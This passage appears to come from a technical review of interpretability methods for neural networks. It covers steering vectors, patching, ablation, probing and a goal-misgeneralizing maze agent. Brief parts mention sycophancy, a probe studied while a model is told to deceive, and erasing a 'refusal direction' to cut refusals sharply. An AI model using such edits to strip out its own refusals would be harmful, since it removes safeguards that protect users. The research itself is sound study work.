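Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same problem in 36 sets of questions with Llama 2 7B. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. Vectors were more reliable when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the behavior overlapped little along v. Both findings suggest that steering fails when no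 single direction represents the behavior.

Across 50 behaviors, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how well steering worked and the size of the difference between positive and negative activations. This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun and colleagues, because two groups whose averages are far apart can still overlap if both are widely spread.

A vector can also reliably produce a behavior other than the one it is named for. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested vectors meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. When the user is wrong, stating the truth means contradicting the user. To separate the two behaviors, the paper used two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. This is in effect a cue-conflict test for the vector.

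They scored each of two models in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the score when the user was wrong. In three, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as one would expect from a vector for contradicting people. But when human raters judged freely written answers, steering DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised the share of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and didn't lower it when the user was right. In Qwen3-14B, the gain when the user was wrong was under 2 points and could have been due to chance. The scoring method therefore partly determines what a vector appears to control.

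### Natural magnitudes

Che and Li examined a vector that strongly controls whether Gemma 2 2B declines to answer a question (*Does the Model Use the Feature?*, 2026). The vector comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. This feature tends to be active when the prompt names a film, song, city or basketball player that the model has no information about. Earlier researchers had steered the model with it and connected it to the model's ability to detect when it lacks information.

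Che and Li reproduced the steering, which adds a vector about twice as long as the activations. On 400 questions about unknown names, it raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, at the last token of the name only, raised the share by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it at that token to the value reached by the original steering, which was higher than any they had observed without intervention, raised the share by 12 points. The original steering also edited the rest of the prompt, which presumably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

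A null result like this could mean that edits of natural size are too weak to have a detectable effect. Che and Li checked this by running the test on a direction for refusing instructions. Moving the activation along that direction to its average value on refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points, so the test can detect an effect when there is one.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with the change that an ordinary prompt causes. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of a task, with the answers either correctly matched or shuffled so that they belonged to the wrong questions. Qwen's task was to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama's was to translate English into Spanish. The researchers steered the models on shuffled prompts and measured how far the output moved toward the right answer. For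 comparison, they measured the effect of patching in the final token's activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Edit at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full length | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activations from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

At full length, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical activation difference between a correct and a shuffled prompt. Shortened to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect. But patching in the real activations from the correct prompt at that layer alone also had almost no effect (last row). Since no edit of that size at that layer could be expected to do much, the failure of the shortened vectors is weak evidence about whether the models use their directions. It is good evidence that the long vectors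 don't work by recreating the activations of a correct prompt.

Edits of natural size can be effective if they are made in the right place. Shih and colleagues trained a language model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Without changing the text, they shifted the activations at one written state by the average difference between two states, limited to 16 dimensions. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. A vector that only favored one answer would not have this effect, so the experiment is strong evidence that the model computes with the edited value.

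Steering at a natural magnitude can still produce unnatural activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does. Requiring an exact match is probably too strict for judging which feature a network relies on, since an activation very close to a natural one may have practically the same effect.

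### Opposite and random directions

Adding a vector might change a behavior only because any large disturbance to the activations would. Subtracting the vector is a simple check, because general disruption would be unlikely to produce opposite effects of nearly equal size. In Qwen3-14B, Luo and colleagues found that adding their vector raised the average score for resisting sycophancy by 4.23, while subtracting it lowered the score by 3.90.

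The effect of steering may depend on its strength. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the language model OLMo toward and away from a category labeled "social". Of the six strengths tested, only 16 and 32 gave significant effects both toward and away from the category, compared with no steering. At those strengths, a random direction also lowered the measure, by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points respectively. At strength 16, the intended vector's effect still differed from the random one's by about 24 points when steering toward the category and 18 points when steering away. The study used only one random direction, so it couldn't estimate how much the effects of random directions vary.

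Luo and colleagues tested 320 random directions, which had on average 26.5% of the effect of the real vector, v. None matched it. This rules out the idea that any direction would do, but it doesn't show that only v would, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to v. Directions that Luo and colleagues built from the model's own activations, at about 73 degrees to v, had 73% of its effect on average.

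A stricter control keeps the original pairs but randomly reverses some of the differences before averaging them. This is meant to remove the concept while preserving everything else about the construction. But a quarter of the resulting vectors were within 60 degrees of v, and the four that had a larger effect than v were all within 37 degrees of it, so using this control partly means comparing v with itself.

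Models also differ in how specific the effect is to the intended vector. In the experiment on shuffled examples, Llama responded to the vector for its task, but its response to four other vectors of equal length was either very small or in the opposite direction. Qwen responded slightly more to three of the other vectors than to the intended one, and only a random direction had a clearly weaker effect.

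Different steering vectors can have the same effect, even when that effect is specific. For small changes, the output shifts by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv. Adding any multiple of a nonzero u therefore gives infinitely many vectors with the same approximate effect. Such a u is like the disconnected directions that complicated activation patching.

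They also report that adding random perpendicular directions made little difference to five traits, such as politeness, in two models. That evidence is weaker than the algebra, because two vectors that both have little effect would also look equivalent. Braun and colleagues provide better support. They found that vectors made with different kinds of prompts all worked on average, and about equally well, although some pairs were almost perpendicular.

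### Comparing interventions at equal strength

Comparing v with another vector requires a common measure of strength. Researchers often give the two vectors the same length, but part of a vector may lie in directions that later layers ignore. Luo and colleagues instead match the change in the output on unrelated prompts, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

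where pᵢ is the probability of word i before steering and qᵢ its probability afterward. They adjust α for each vector until this number is nearly the same, without looking at the behavior under study.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, showed that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. They used pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects and checked whether an edit made the model prefer "are" to "is", or the reverse. Each edit added a difference between the two sentences' features. They kept the features fixed but calculated how active each one was in two ways, to test whether both gave the same result when the edits were equally strong.

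In Llama 3.1 8B, the reference edit changed the preferred verb on 175 of 304 new inputs. With the total length matched, the alternative edit missed 11 of those changes and changed the verb on one other input, and the effects of the two edits differed by 0.181 logits on average. With the KL divergence matched, the alternative edit produced the same preferred verb as the reference on every input, and the average difference was 0.021 logits.

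Length predicted effects even less well for edits that Zhang and colleagues constructed to differ as much as possible in direction while having equal length at every token. In a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, the effects of these edits differed from those of the reference by 0.752 logits on average. Matching the KL divergence reduced the difference to 0.028 logits on the 478 of 504 inputs where a match was possible.

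KL matching has an advantage here because it uses the model's output on the input being tested, and that output includes the two verbs. When Zhang and colleagues left both verbs out of the calculation, the gap on the 304 inputs was 0.029 and two verb changes were lost. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", however, matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement. Researchers who claim that one direction has more effect than another should therefore state which quantity they held equal.

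### Erasing the same direction

If a network relies on v, removing v should weaken the behavior that adding it produces. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports such a case. Adding a direction to a language model produced responses that the study calls "derailing". Projecting the same direction out of all 80 layers reduced these responses from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailing responses. The model probably uses this direction, though some derailing remains after its removal.

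Che and Li found cases where adding a direction and removing it give conflicting results. They set the activation along a direction to its value on a matched prompt, which is steering with α chosen separately for each input. The table gives the recovery from patching each direction in and out.

| What they edited | Patched in | Patched out |
|---|---|---|
| 147 features for singular and plural, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |
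| Direction for unknown names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Direction for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Single feature for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The Pythia features pass both tests. Adding the Llama direction is nearly enough to make the model decline to answer, but removing it has little effect, perhaps because other activations carry the same information. The Gemma direction matters more when removed than when added, so the model seems to need it together with something else. Testing by steering alone would have made the Llama direction look almost as important as the Pythia features.

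The effect of removing a direction also depends on where the experimenter removes it. Removing the refusal direction at one layer and one token lowered refusals by about 5 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

Different interventions can also agree that a direction has little effect on a network's output. *Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) studied networks that control a robot as it follows a moving person. When something knocks the robot sideways, a direction in the activations indicates which way it turned. Patching that direction alone had only a few percent of the effect of reversing the turn in the video, and steering along it or erasing it barely changed the robot's next move.

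### An agent that can be redirected by an offset

A 2026 experiment on an agent trained to play the game Heist shows how much the choice of edit matters. In Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The experimenter put the agent in a maze with no locks and one item in each of four arms, so it could go to any item first. It took the blue key first in 93% of runs.

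The experimenter then added the same number to every activation in one layer, which is steering with v = (1, 1, …, 1). An offset of +4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of runs, while an offset of −5.8 made it take the red key first in only 52%. The agent could still find its way around the maze, so the offset hadn't broken the network. Vectors aimed at particular items worked far less well.

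The proposed explanation is that strongly negative activations mark regions the agent has yet to visit, and that they rise toward zero as it collects the items there. In one channel the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. A positive offset would then make the activations resemble those of a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This fits the result for green but not for red, since red is the last key and should need a larger positive offset. In an earlier layer, an offset of +0.30 did steer the agent to the red key in 75% of runs, so even the sign of the offset that worked for red differed between layers. The experimenter doubts that the offset works through the mechanism the agent normally uses to choose a target.

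Setting one channel to a chosen value at a single position could also redirect the agent, but most of the edits that worked needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, which raises the same doubt.

Setting whole regions to zero worked without such extreme values. When the experimenter zeroed the activations for three arms of the maze, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Zero is within the normal range, so this is much better evidence that the agent ordinarily uses these activations to decide where to go. However, a zeroed region that still contains a key may never occur in play. The agent also avoided the zeroed arms whichever items they held, so the edit controls where the agent goes but doesn't show how it recognizes a blue key.

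## Probing, and cues that are decodable but unused

Many of the directions that researchers erase or steer along come from a probe trained on the network's activations. Probing needs only one ordinary run of the network per input, but an accurate probe is not enough to show that the network uses the cue. The accuracy may come from what the probe itself has learned, or from another cue that accompanies the one of interest. Even when the activations do encode the cue, the network may not use it.

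### Training and scoring a probe

To probe for shape, an experimenter runs a trained network on labeled pictures of cats and elephants and records the activations h at one layer. The network itself doesn't change. A linear probe estimates the probability that a picture has a cat's shape as

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training adjusts the direction w and the constant b to minimize the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. With more than two labels, the probe computes one weighted sum per label and picks the label with the largest sum. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on pictures held out of training.

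A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. If 80% of the pictures show cats, a probe that always answers "cat" is right 80% of the time. Belinkov describes other baselines, such as a probe trained on a simpler representation of the input or on a version of the network with random weights. Random networks preserve a good deal of information about the input, as the experiment with large and small letters showed, so the accuracy of this baseline can be high. To estimate an upper limit on accuracy, some researchers train a separate model to predict the cue directly from the input.

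A flexible probe may also memorize the answers. Suppose the cue is a word's part of speech. The activations at a word usually reveal which word it is, so a probe could learn from its own training data that "cat" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, even if the network had never grouped words that way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), whose work Belinkov reviews, measured this with control tasks. A control task keeps the activations but randomizes the labels, for example by making "cat" a verb and "eat" an adjective wherever they occur. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang then calculated

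selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A probe's selectivity is a different quantity from the selectivity of an intervention. In a made-up example, a nonlinear probe gets 97% of the real labels and 92% of the random ones right, while a linear probe gets 95% and 70%. The linear probe is less accurate, but its selectivity is 25 points instead of 5, so its result is more informative about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tended to have high selectivity and nonlinear ones low selectivity. The method suits properties of single words best, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences.

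Pimentel and colleagues, also cited in Belinkov's review, disagree that simple probes are better. They argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since a powerful probe is better for finding out whether information is present at all, and a linear probe for finding out whether it is easy to extract. Neither probe shows whether the rest of the network uses the information.

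### When another cue gives the answer

Control tasks don't detect a probe that succeeds by using a different cue. Suppose a layer encodes only texture, and shape and texture agree in 90% of the pictures. A probe trained to predict shape can use the texture and be right 90% of the time. It would pass a control task easily, because it hasn't memorized anything.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated this with a skin cancer classifier whose training images contained no microscope lenses. They inserted a picture of a lens into some of the test images, mostly ones showing melanoma. Across nine test sets, the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the lens rose with this correlation, reaching 12% of the total across 18 concepts, though the network was the same every time. The network recognizes melanoma,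 which predicted the lens more strongly as the correlation rose.

They propose a different measure, which divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts at once and assigns any shared variance to the concept that contributes most. By this measure, the lens accounted for less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers in all nine test sets. In networks trained with the lens on more and more melanoma images, its share of the output layer's variance rose from about 0% to 43%. The network trained without the lens and one trained with it on 40% of melanoma images both encoded it in early layers, but the first filtered it out over the last few layers, while the second kept it through to the output.

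Vocabulary caused the same problem in a language-model experiment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, trained probes to tell navigation prompts from logic prompts. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images, the probes were 100% accurate in each of the 32 layers. The prompts used different words, such as "left" and "forward" in one task and "True" and "False" in the other, so perfect accuracy did not show where the model reasons about space. The researchers therefore also probed within the navigation task. At the layer where their interventions had the most effect, a probe predicted with 84% accuracy whether the described route ended ahead of or behind its start, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer.

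The most direct remedy is to probe on inputs in which the cues vary independently, which for shape and texture means conflict images. A probe that relies only on texture then predicts shape no better than chance.

### Signal strength and use

Like probe accuracy, the share of activation variance that a feature explains is not a reliable guide to how much a network relies on that feature. Let s and t stand for shape and texture, each +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant, and suppose they vary independently. A network has activations h₁ = 3t and h₂ = s, and its output is h₁/3 + h₂ = t + s. Changing either cue changes the output by 2, so the network relies on them equally. But h₁ has a variance of 9 and h₂ a variance of 1, so texture accounts for 90% of the variance in the activations and shape for 10%. Linear probes would decode both cues perfectly.

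Trained networks show similar differences. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The network had one output for an easy feature, the value of a single input, and another for a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned to compute both perfectly on new examples. Both features still had to be read out of the last layer before the output in the same way, with a weighted sum.

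To measure how strongly the layer represented a feature, they reversed the direction of a probe and predicted the activations from the feature. If ĥ(x) is the best linear prediction of the activations for input x, and h(x) is measured from its average, the share of variance is

R² = 1 − Σ‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² / Σ‖h(x)‖².

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from this work in which the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. The two directions with the most variance separated the inputs by the easy feature alone. Plotting the activations along those directions would have shown no sign of the hard feature, even though computing it was half of the network's task.

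Part of the gap arises because the network learned the easy feature first, and the variance explained by that feature kept growing long after the network had learned it. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest seems to come from the number of ways to represent the hard feature. A network can compute it through various intermediate steps, each of which produces a different pattern of activations, so the feature's own value explains only some of the variance that the computation causes. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every combination of the relevant inputs, the gap disappeared.

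These results also limit what dividing up the variance can show about the middle layers of the skin-cancer network. A cue that accounts for little of the variance there might still strongly affect the network's answers. At the output layer, a cue's share of the variance is closer to a measure of reliance, because the variance there is variance in the answers themselves.

### An unused copy and an unused cue

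Geiger and colleagues give a small network in which a probe succeeds on a unit that has no effect at all. For three digits i, j and k, it computes

u₁ = i + j, u₂ = i + j + k, u₃ = k,

and its output is 0·u₁ + 1·u₂ + 0·u₃. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. The first unit encodes the sum i + j perfectly, so a probe needs only to copy it. But setting that unit to 9, or to any other number, leaves the output at 6, because its output weight is zero.

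Improving the probe could not reveal this, because the probe has no access to the output weights. The example therefore proves that decodability doesn't imply use, whereas experiments can show only how often a cue is decodable but unused.

However, it doesn't show that the network ignores i + j. Changing the input to (4, 5, 3) raises the output from 6 to 12, because the sum also reaches the output through the second unit. The network leaves one copy of the sum unused. In network A of the earlier toy example, by contrast, the output doesn't depend on shape by any route, so the cue itself is unused. A patch or an ablation at one place can identify an unused copy, but showing that a cue is unused requires changing the cue in the input or intervening on every route from it to the output.

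### Shape in networks that answer by texture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith probed two networks on the original conflict images. These combine 16 shapes with 16 textures, so a probe can't use texture to predict shape, and guessing is right 6.25% of the time. The researchers trained one linear classifier to predict the shape and another to predict the texture, and tested them on objects and texture samples held back from training. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy with how often the networks' own answers matched each cue.

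| Network and layers probed | Shape decoded | Texture decoded | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, before final pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% | 44.9% |

AlexNet and ResNet-50 both preferred texture, yet shape was easy to decode from both. Throughout AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to decode than texture, though texture became more decodable from one layer to the next. In the fully connected layers that follow, which turn image features into a class, shape became less decodable and texture more so. Shape also became less decodable in ResNet-50 when it averaged its activations over all positions. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suggest that the classification layers remove shape information, but the layers may instead just make it harder for a linear classifier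 to read.

Comparing 77.9% with 65.6% doesn't show which cue the layers hold more information about, because the two classifiers had different tasks and texture may be harder to identify in these images. When people tried to name the texture instead of the shape, they were right only 14.2% of the time.

AlexNet does use shape. Its answers matched the shape about three times as often as expected by chance, and other tests found that texture-biased networks can use shape when it appears alone. AlexNet is more like network B in the toy example, which relies on both cues but follows texture when the two conflict. The probe shows that shape information was available in the convolutional layers, so the preference for texture isn't due to a failure to detect shape.

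Another measurement in the same paper shows how weak the signal can be. The researchers classified each conflict image by the five images with the most similar activations late in the network. In a ResNet-50 with a slightly different design, this method picked images with the same texture 60.5% of the time and images with the same shape 4.3% of the time. Distances between activations mostly reflect the cues with the most variance, but a linear probe can find a cue with very little variance.

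In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) looked for information about shape and texture in individual units. They compared pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and pairs with the same texture but different shapes. If a unit's activations are correlated across pairs that share a shape, the unit carries some information about shape. They used these correlations to estimate the share of units devoted to each cue at five stages of ResNet-50.

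| Stage | Ordinary training: shape | Ordinary training: texture | Repainted images: shape | Repainted images: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

Training on repainted images, which makes a network classify mostly by shape, hardly changed the first three stages but did change the last two. The two networks therefore seem to start with much the same information but use it differently. The method converts the average correlations into percentages with a formula that compresses large differences, so the percentages aren't counts of units. Comparing stages and networks is more informative than any single figure.

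### Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

Testing whether a network uses a property requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much its predictions got worse. They found that a probe's accuracy for a property was not correlated with how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

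This result mattered because many researchers had used probe accuracy to rank properties by importance. The size of each effect is less certain, because amnesic probing removed the properties with INLP, which can delete far more than the property itself. Some of the damage may have come from losing other information, and the amount could differ between properties.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found that probe accuracy didn't reflect a linguistic property's importance, but used a different kind of removal. For each property, the researchers removed the attention heads in GPT-2 that were most essential to it, leaving 48 of 144, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Removing the same number of heads each time kept the comparison between properties fair in one respect. But as the paper acknowledges, a model without two thirds of its attention heads has lost much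 more than one property.

However, Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when a probe could extract it more easily. The study measured ease of extraction by how compactly a probe could encode the labels, which accounts for the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy. Such a probe may be a reasonable way to choose which cues to test first.

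Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a useful direction do the work. They studied Gemma 2 9B as it judged factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. They started from an existing probe for truth and used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into 16,384 features. They then ranked the features in two ways:

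- by alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i;
- by how much a small change in the feature would change the difference between the logits for "True" and "False".

The two lists shared only 22 of their top 200 features, though about two would be expected by chance. The researchers removed these shared features, an equal number that ranked high only for the probe, and an equal number of random ones. The table shows how often the model's answer changed.

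| Test | Shared features | Probe-only features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 16 to 54 shared features | 13.0% to 26.9% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Average of five repeats, 23 shared features | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| New statements, 28 shared features | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The model always gave one of the two permitted answers, so the changes didn't reflect a general breakdown. Removing the probe-only features affected the answers less than removing the shared ones did, but it shifted the probe's output about five times as much. The probe and the model therefore rely on partly different features.

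The 27% and 6% figures exaggerate the contrast. On new statements it was 12.2% against 8.5%, and the probe-only features still had several times the effect of random ones. The shared features also had an advantage because the researchers had selected them partly for their estimated influence on the output. Alignment with the probe also doesn't account for how active a feature is, and removing a rarely active feature can't do much. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's reading, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most aligned features. Much of the probe's apparent failure to find the important features therefore came from looking only at its weights.

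Zhang and colleagues found a direction in the model BAGEL that a probe can read but whose removal doesn't have the expected effect. BAGEL uses one pathway to interpret images and another to generate them, and the direction separates text from images in the interpreting pathway. In text-only prompts, it distinguished navigation from logic with 73% accuracy at one late layer, significantly better than random directions did. If it carried something specific to spatial reasoning, removing it should have hurt navigation more than logic. It didn't, and removing 16 directions at once lowered accuracy by 32 points on the logic tasks but only 20 on the spatial ones. These large losses mean that the model uses the 16 directions, but not specifically for spatial reasoning.

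*Representation Is Not Reliance*, a 2026 conference paper on image classifiers, compared networks trained with and without a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but has nothing to do with the task. The researchers identified visual patterns that carry the shortcut in the network trained with it, and found that the same patterns were still distinguishable in the network trained without it. In that second network, the patterns even predicted the label when the test images restored the correlation between shortcut and label. In the network trained with the shortcut, weakening the patterns changed how much its predictions relied on them. Both networks contained the patterns, so only an intervention or a change in the input could show which one depended on them.

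### Causal activations that are hard to decode

A network can also use information that a probe fails to decode. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts from one to ten black squares and rectangles in simple images without error. They patched activations between images with different numbers of objects and trained linear probes to predict the exact count from the activations at an object's position and from the class token.

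| Activations | Exact count decodable | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object position, middle layers | weakly | changes it |
| Object position, final layers | above 90% | none |
| Class token, middle layers | above 90% | none |
| Class token, final layers | above 90% | changes it |

Suppose one image contains a square and a rectangle, and another contains only the square. In the middle layers, copying the square's activations from the first image into the run on the second changed the answer from one to two, even though the square was in both images. The square's activations evidently carried some information about the rest of the image.

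That information was incomplete. With images of three or four objects, patching in the middle layers raised the count, but often not to the full number. The activations at one object may indicate that there are more objects without specifying how many. This would help explain the weak probes, because they had to choose the exact count from ten possibilities, while the main patching test only needed to change the count from one to two. A probe that only had to distinguish one object from more than one might have succeeded. The probes also had only 750 training examples, one object position per image, which is fewer than the 768 activations at each position. However, the same amount of data was enough in the final layers.

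The other mismatch is easier to explain. The class token produces the answer, so activations at object positions cannot affect it once the last layer has finished. They can contain a perfect count and still be unused copies. In the middle layers, the class token already contains a good estimate, but a patch there probably has no effect because later layers overwrite it with information from the object positions. Huang and Chang offer a similar account and describe it as preliminary.

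Zhang and colleagues report an even sharper contrast in Qwen3-VL-8B, another model trained on text and images. When they removed one direction at layer 8 while the model worked on text-only problems, accuracy on questions about colored objects fell by 75.7 points, while accuracy on a logic task rose by 2.0. Yet a probe that used only this direction told navigation prompts from logic prompts with just 54% accuracy (chance is 50%). Probes on random directions averaged 82.5%, and a probe on all the activations reached 100%.

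A researcher who looked for important directions by testing how well they identify the task would therefore have missed one of the most important. But the result doesn't show that the direction's content is hard to decode. Removing the direction had almost no effect on navigation in this model, so there was little reason to expect it to distinguish navigation from logic. Removing it did affect answers to questions about colored objects, so a fairer test would probe for the information the model needs to answer those questions.

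### Why unused information persists

Much of the information a probe can decode comes directly from the input. A network can ignore a cue without erasing it, because later weights can give it no influence. In the experiment with easy and hard features, a linear probe could recover the easy feature from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. In a related test that Belinkov describes, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

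A probe can also make a network look more capable than it is by picking up information from the input. Zhang and colleagues used a probe on the activations of a model called Emu3 to predict whether a route ended ahead of or behind the start, with 90% accuracy. The model itself answered only 12% to 18% of the same navigation questions correctly. They conclude that the model has the information but fails to use it. But the probe worked best at the first layer they tested, before the model could have done much reasoning, so the probe itself may have been adding up the words for forward and backward steps. The questions also had only two possible answers, so a model that scores far below 50% probably has trouble giving an answer in the right form, whether or not its activations contain the information.

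A feature that doesn't affect one output may still affect another. The network that computes an easy and a hard feature needs both in its last hidden layer, but its answer about the easy feature doesn't depend on the hard one. An experimenter who looked only at that answer would correctly find that the hard feature is decodable but unused for it, and would be wrong to conclude that the network doesn't use it at all. This problem is common in language models because the activations at one word also influence predictions at later words, so a property that has no effect on the next word may affect the prediction several words later.

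Other information appears too late to affect the output. In the counting network, the object positions contain the exact count only in the final layers, when the class token no longer reads from them. A vision transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the steps that gather the count into the class token may also gather it at the object positions as a by-product. Information can also remain decodable after the network has stopped using it. After the lock-in that Wang and Lu observed in image classifiers, a probe could still decode the background at its original position, even though patching there would have almost no effect on the output.

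### What a failed probe shows

A linear probe can fail because the information is encoded nonlinearly, in a form that later layers may still be able to use. The probe may also be trained on too few examples, or applied to the wrong layer or position. Training the same probe with the same number of examples on a cue known to be present would help rule out a lack of data.

Even the best possible probe can fail to decode a cue that the network relies on completely. The hard feature in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues is whether W + X + Y + Z is odd, where each letter is 0 or 1. Changing W always changes the answer. But if the four inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, W is 1 in half of the cases where the sum is odd and half of the cases where it is even. So no probe, however complex, can predict W better than chance from a layer that has kept the answer and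 discarded the four inputs.

Lampinen and colleagues give a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them first. The calculation depends on the original numbers throughout, but someone without the key would see nothing recognizable in the intermediate results. There is no reason to expect ordinary networks to encrypt their activations, but the parity example requires only a cue whose meaning depends on other cues.

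A failed linear probe is most informative just before the output of a classifier, because the classifier's final step is also linear. If no linear probe there can do better than a constant guess, then by the theorem behind LEACE the average activation is the same for every value of the cue, and so are the average logits. This doesn't quite show that the network ignores the cue, which could still raise the logit for some images and lower it for others. Changing the cue in the input would show whether the network uses it for the images tested. In the parity network, changing W would change the answer every time, regardless of the probe results.

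## One maze-solving network under every method

Researchers have tried conflict tests, ablation, patching and steering on one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. Its two cues, the cheese and the top-right corner, have clear positions in the maze, which makes it unusually easy to compare the agent's behavior with its activations. Evan Hubinger proposed this kind of maze in 2019 as a way to produce goal misgeneralization, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt it for experiments on preventing the problem.

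### The network and its training

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks of the same design, placing the cheese for network n on a random open square among the top-right n × n squares of the maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5. That network trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes and received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. The mazes measure from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares and contain no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The agent always starts in the bottom-left corner.

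At each step, the network receives a 64 × 64 color image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for five actions: moving in one of four directions or staying put. It has no memory, so its choice depends only on the current image. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, arranged in three blocks. Each block halves the resolution and then applies two residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. Fully connected layers at the end compute the action probabilities.

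Mini and colleagues intervened on a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network, after the first residual block of the second main block. Convolutions pass information only between nearby positions, so at this depth the activations in one part of a channel mostly describe the corresponding part of the maze.

Training made both cues useful to this network. With n = 1, the cheese is always in the corner, and the network trained that way never detours to reach cheese. With n = 5, an agent that always walked to the corner would often miss the cheese. The network learned to reach it in almost every training episode, so it must rely on the cheese for at least the last few steps. The corner is a good enough cue for the rest of the route.

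### Decision squares

Even when the cheese is outside the training region, it may lie on the way to the corner, and then the two cues agree. In other mazes, the paths to the cheese and the corner split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square, which makes each of these mazes a cue-conflict test. Only the position of the cheese is new, so the images are much closer to the network's training images than a picture of a cat with elephant skin is to an image classifier's.

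The network was run once in each of 10,000 random mazes. The analysis covers the 5,239 runs in which the maze had a decision square and the cheese was outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, although this network is best known for ignoring it. The other 28.6% include some runs in which the agent went to neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. In one, it settled in a dead end well below the corner.

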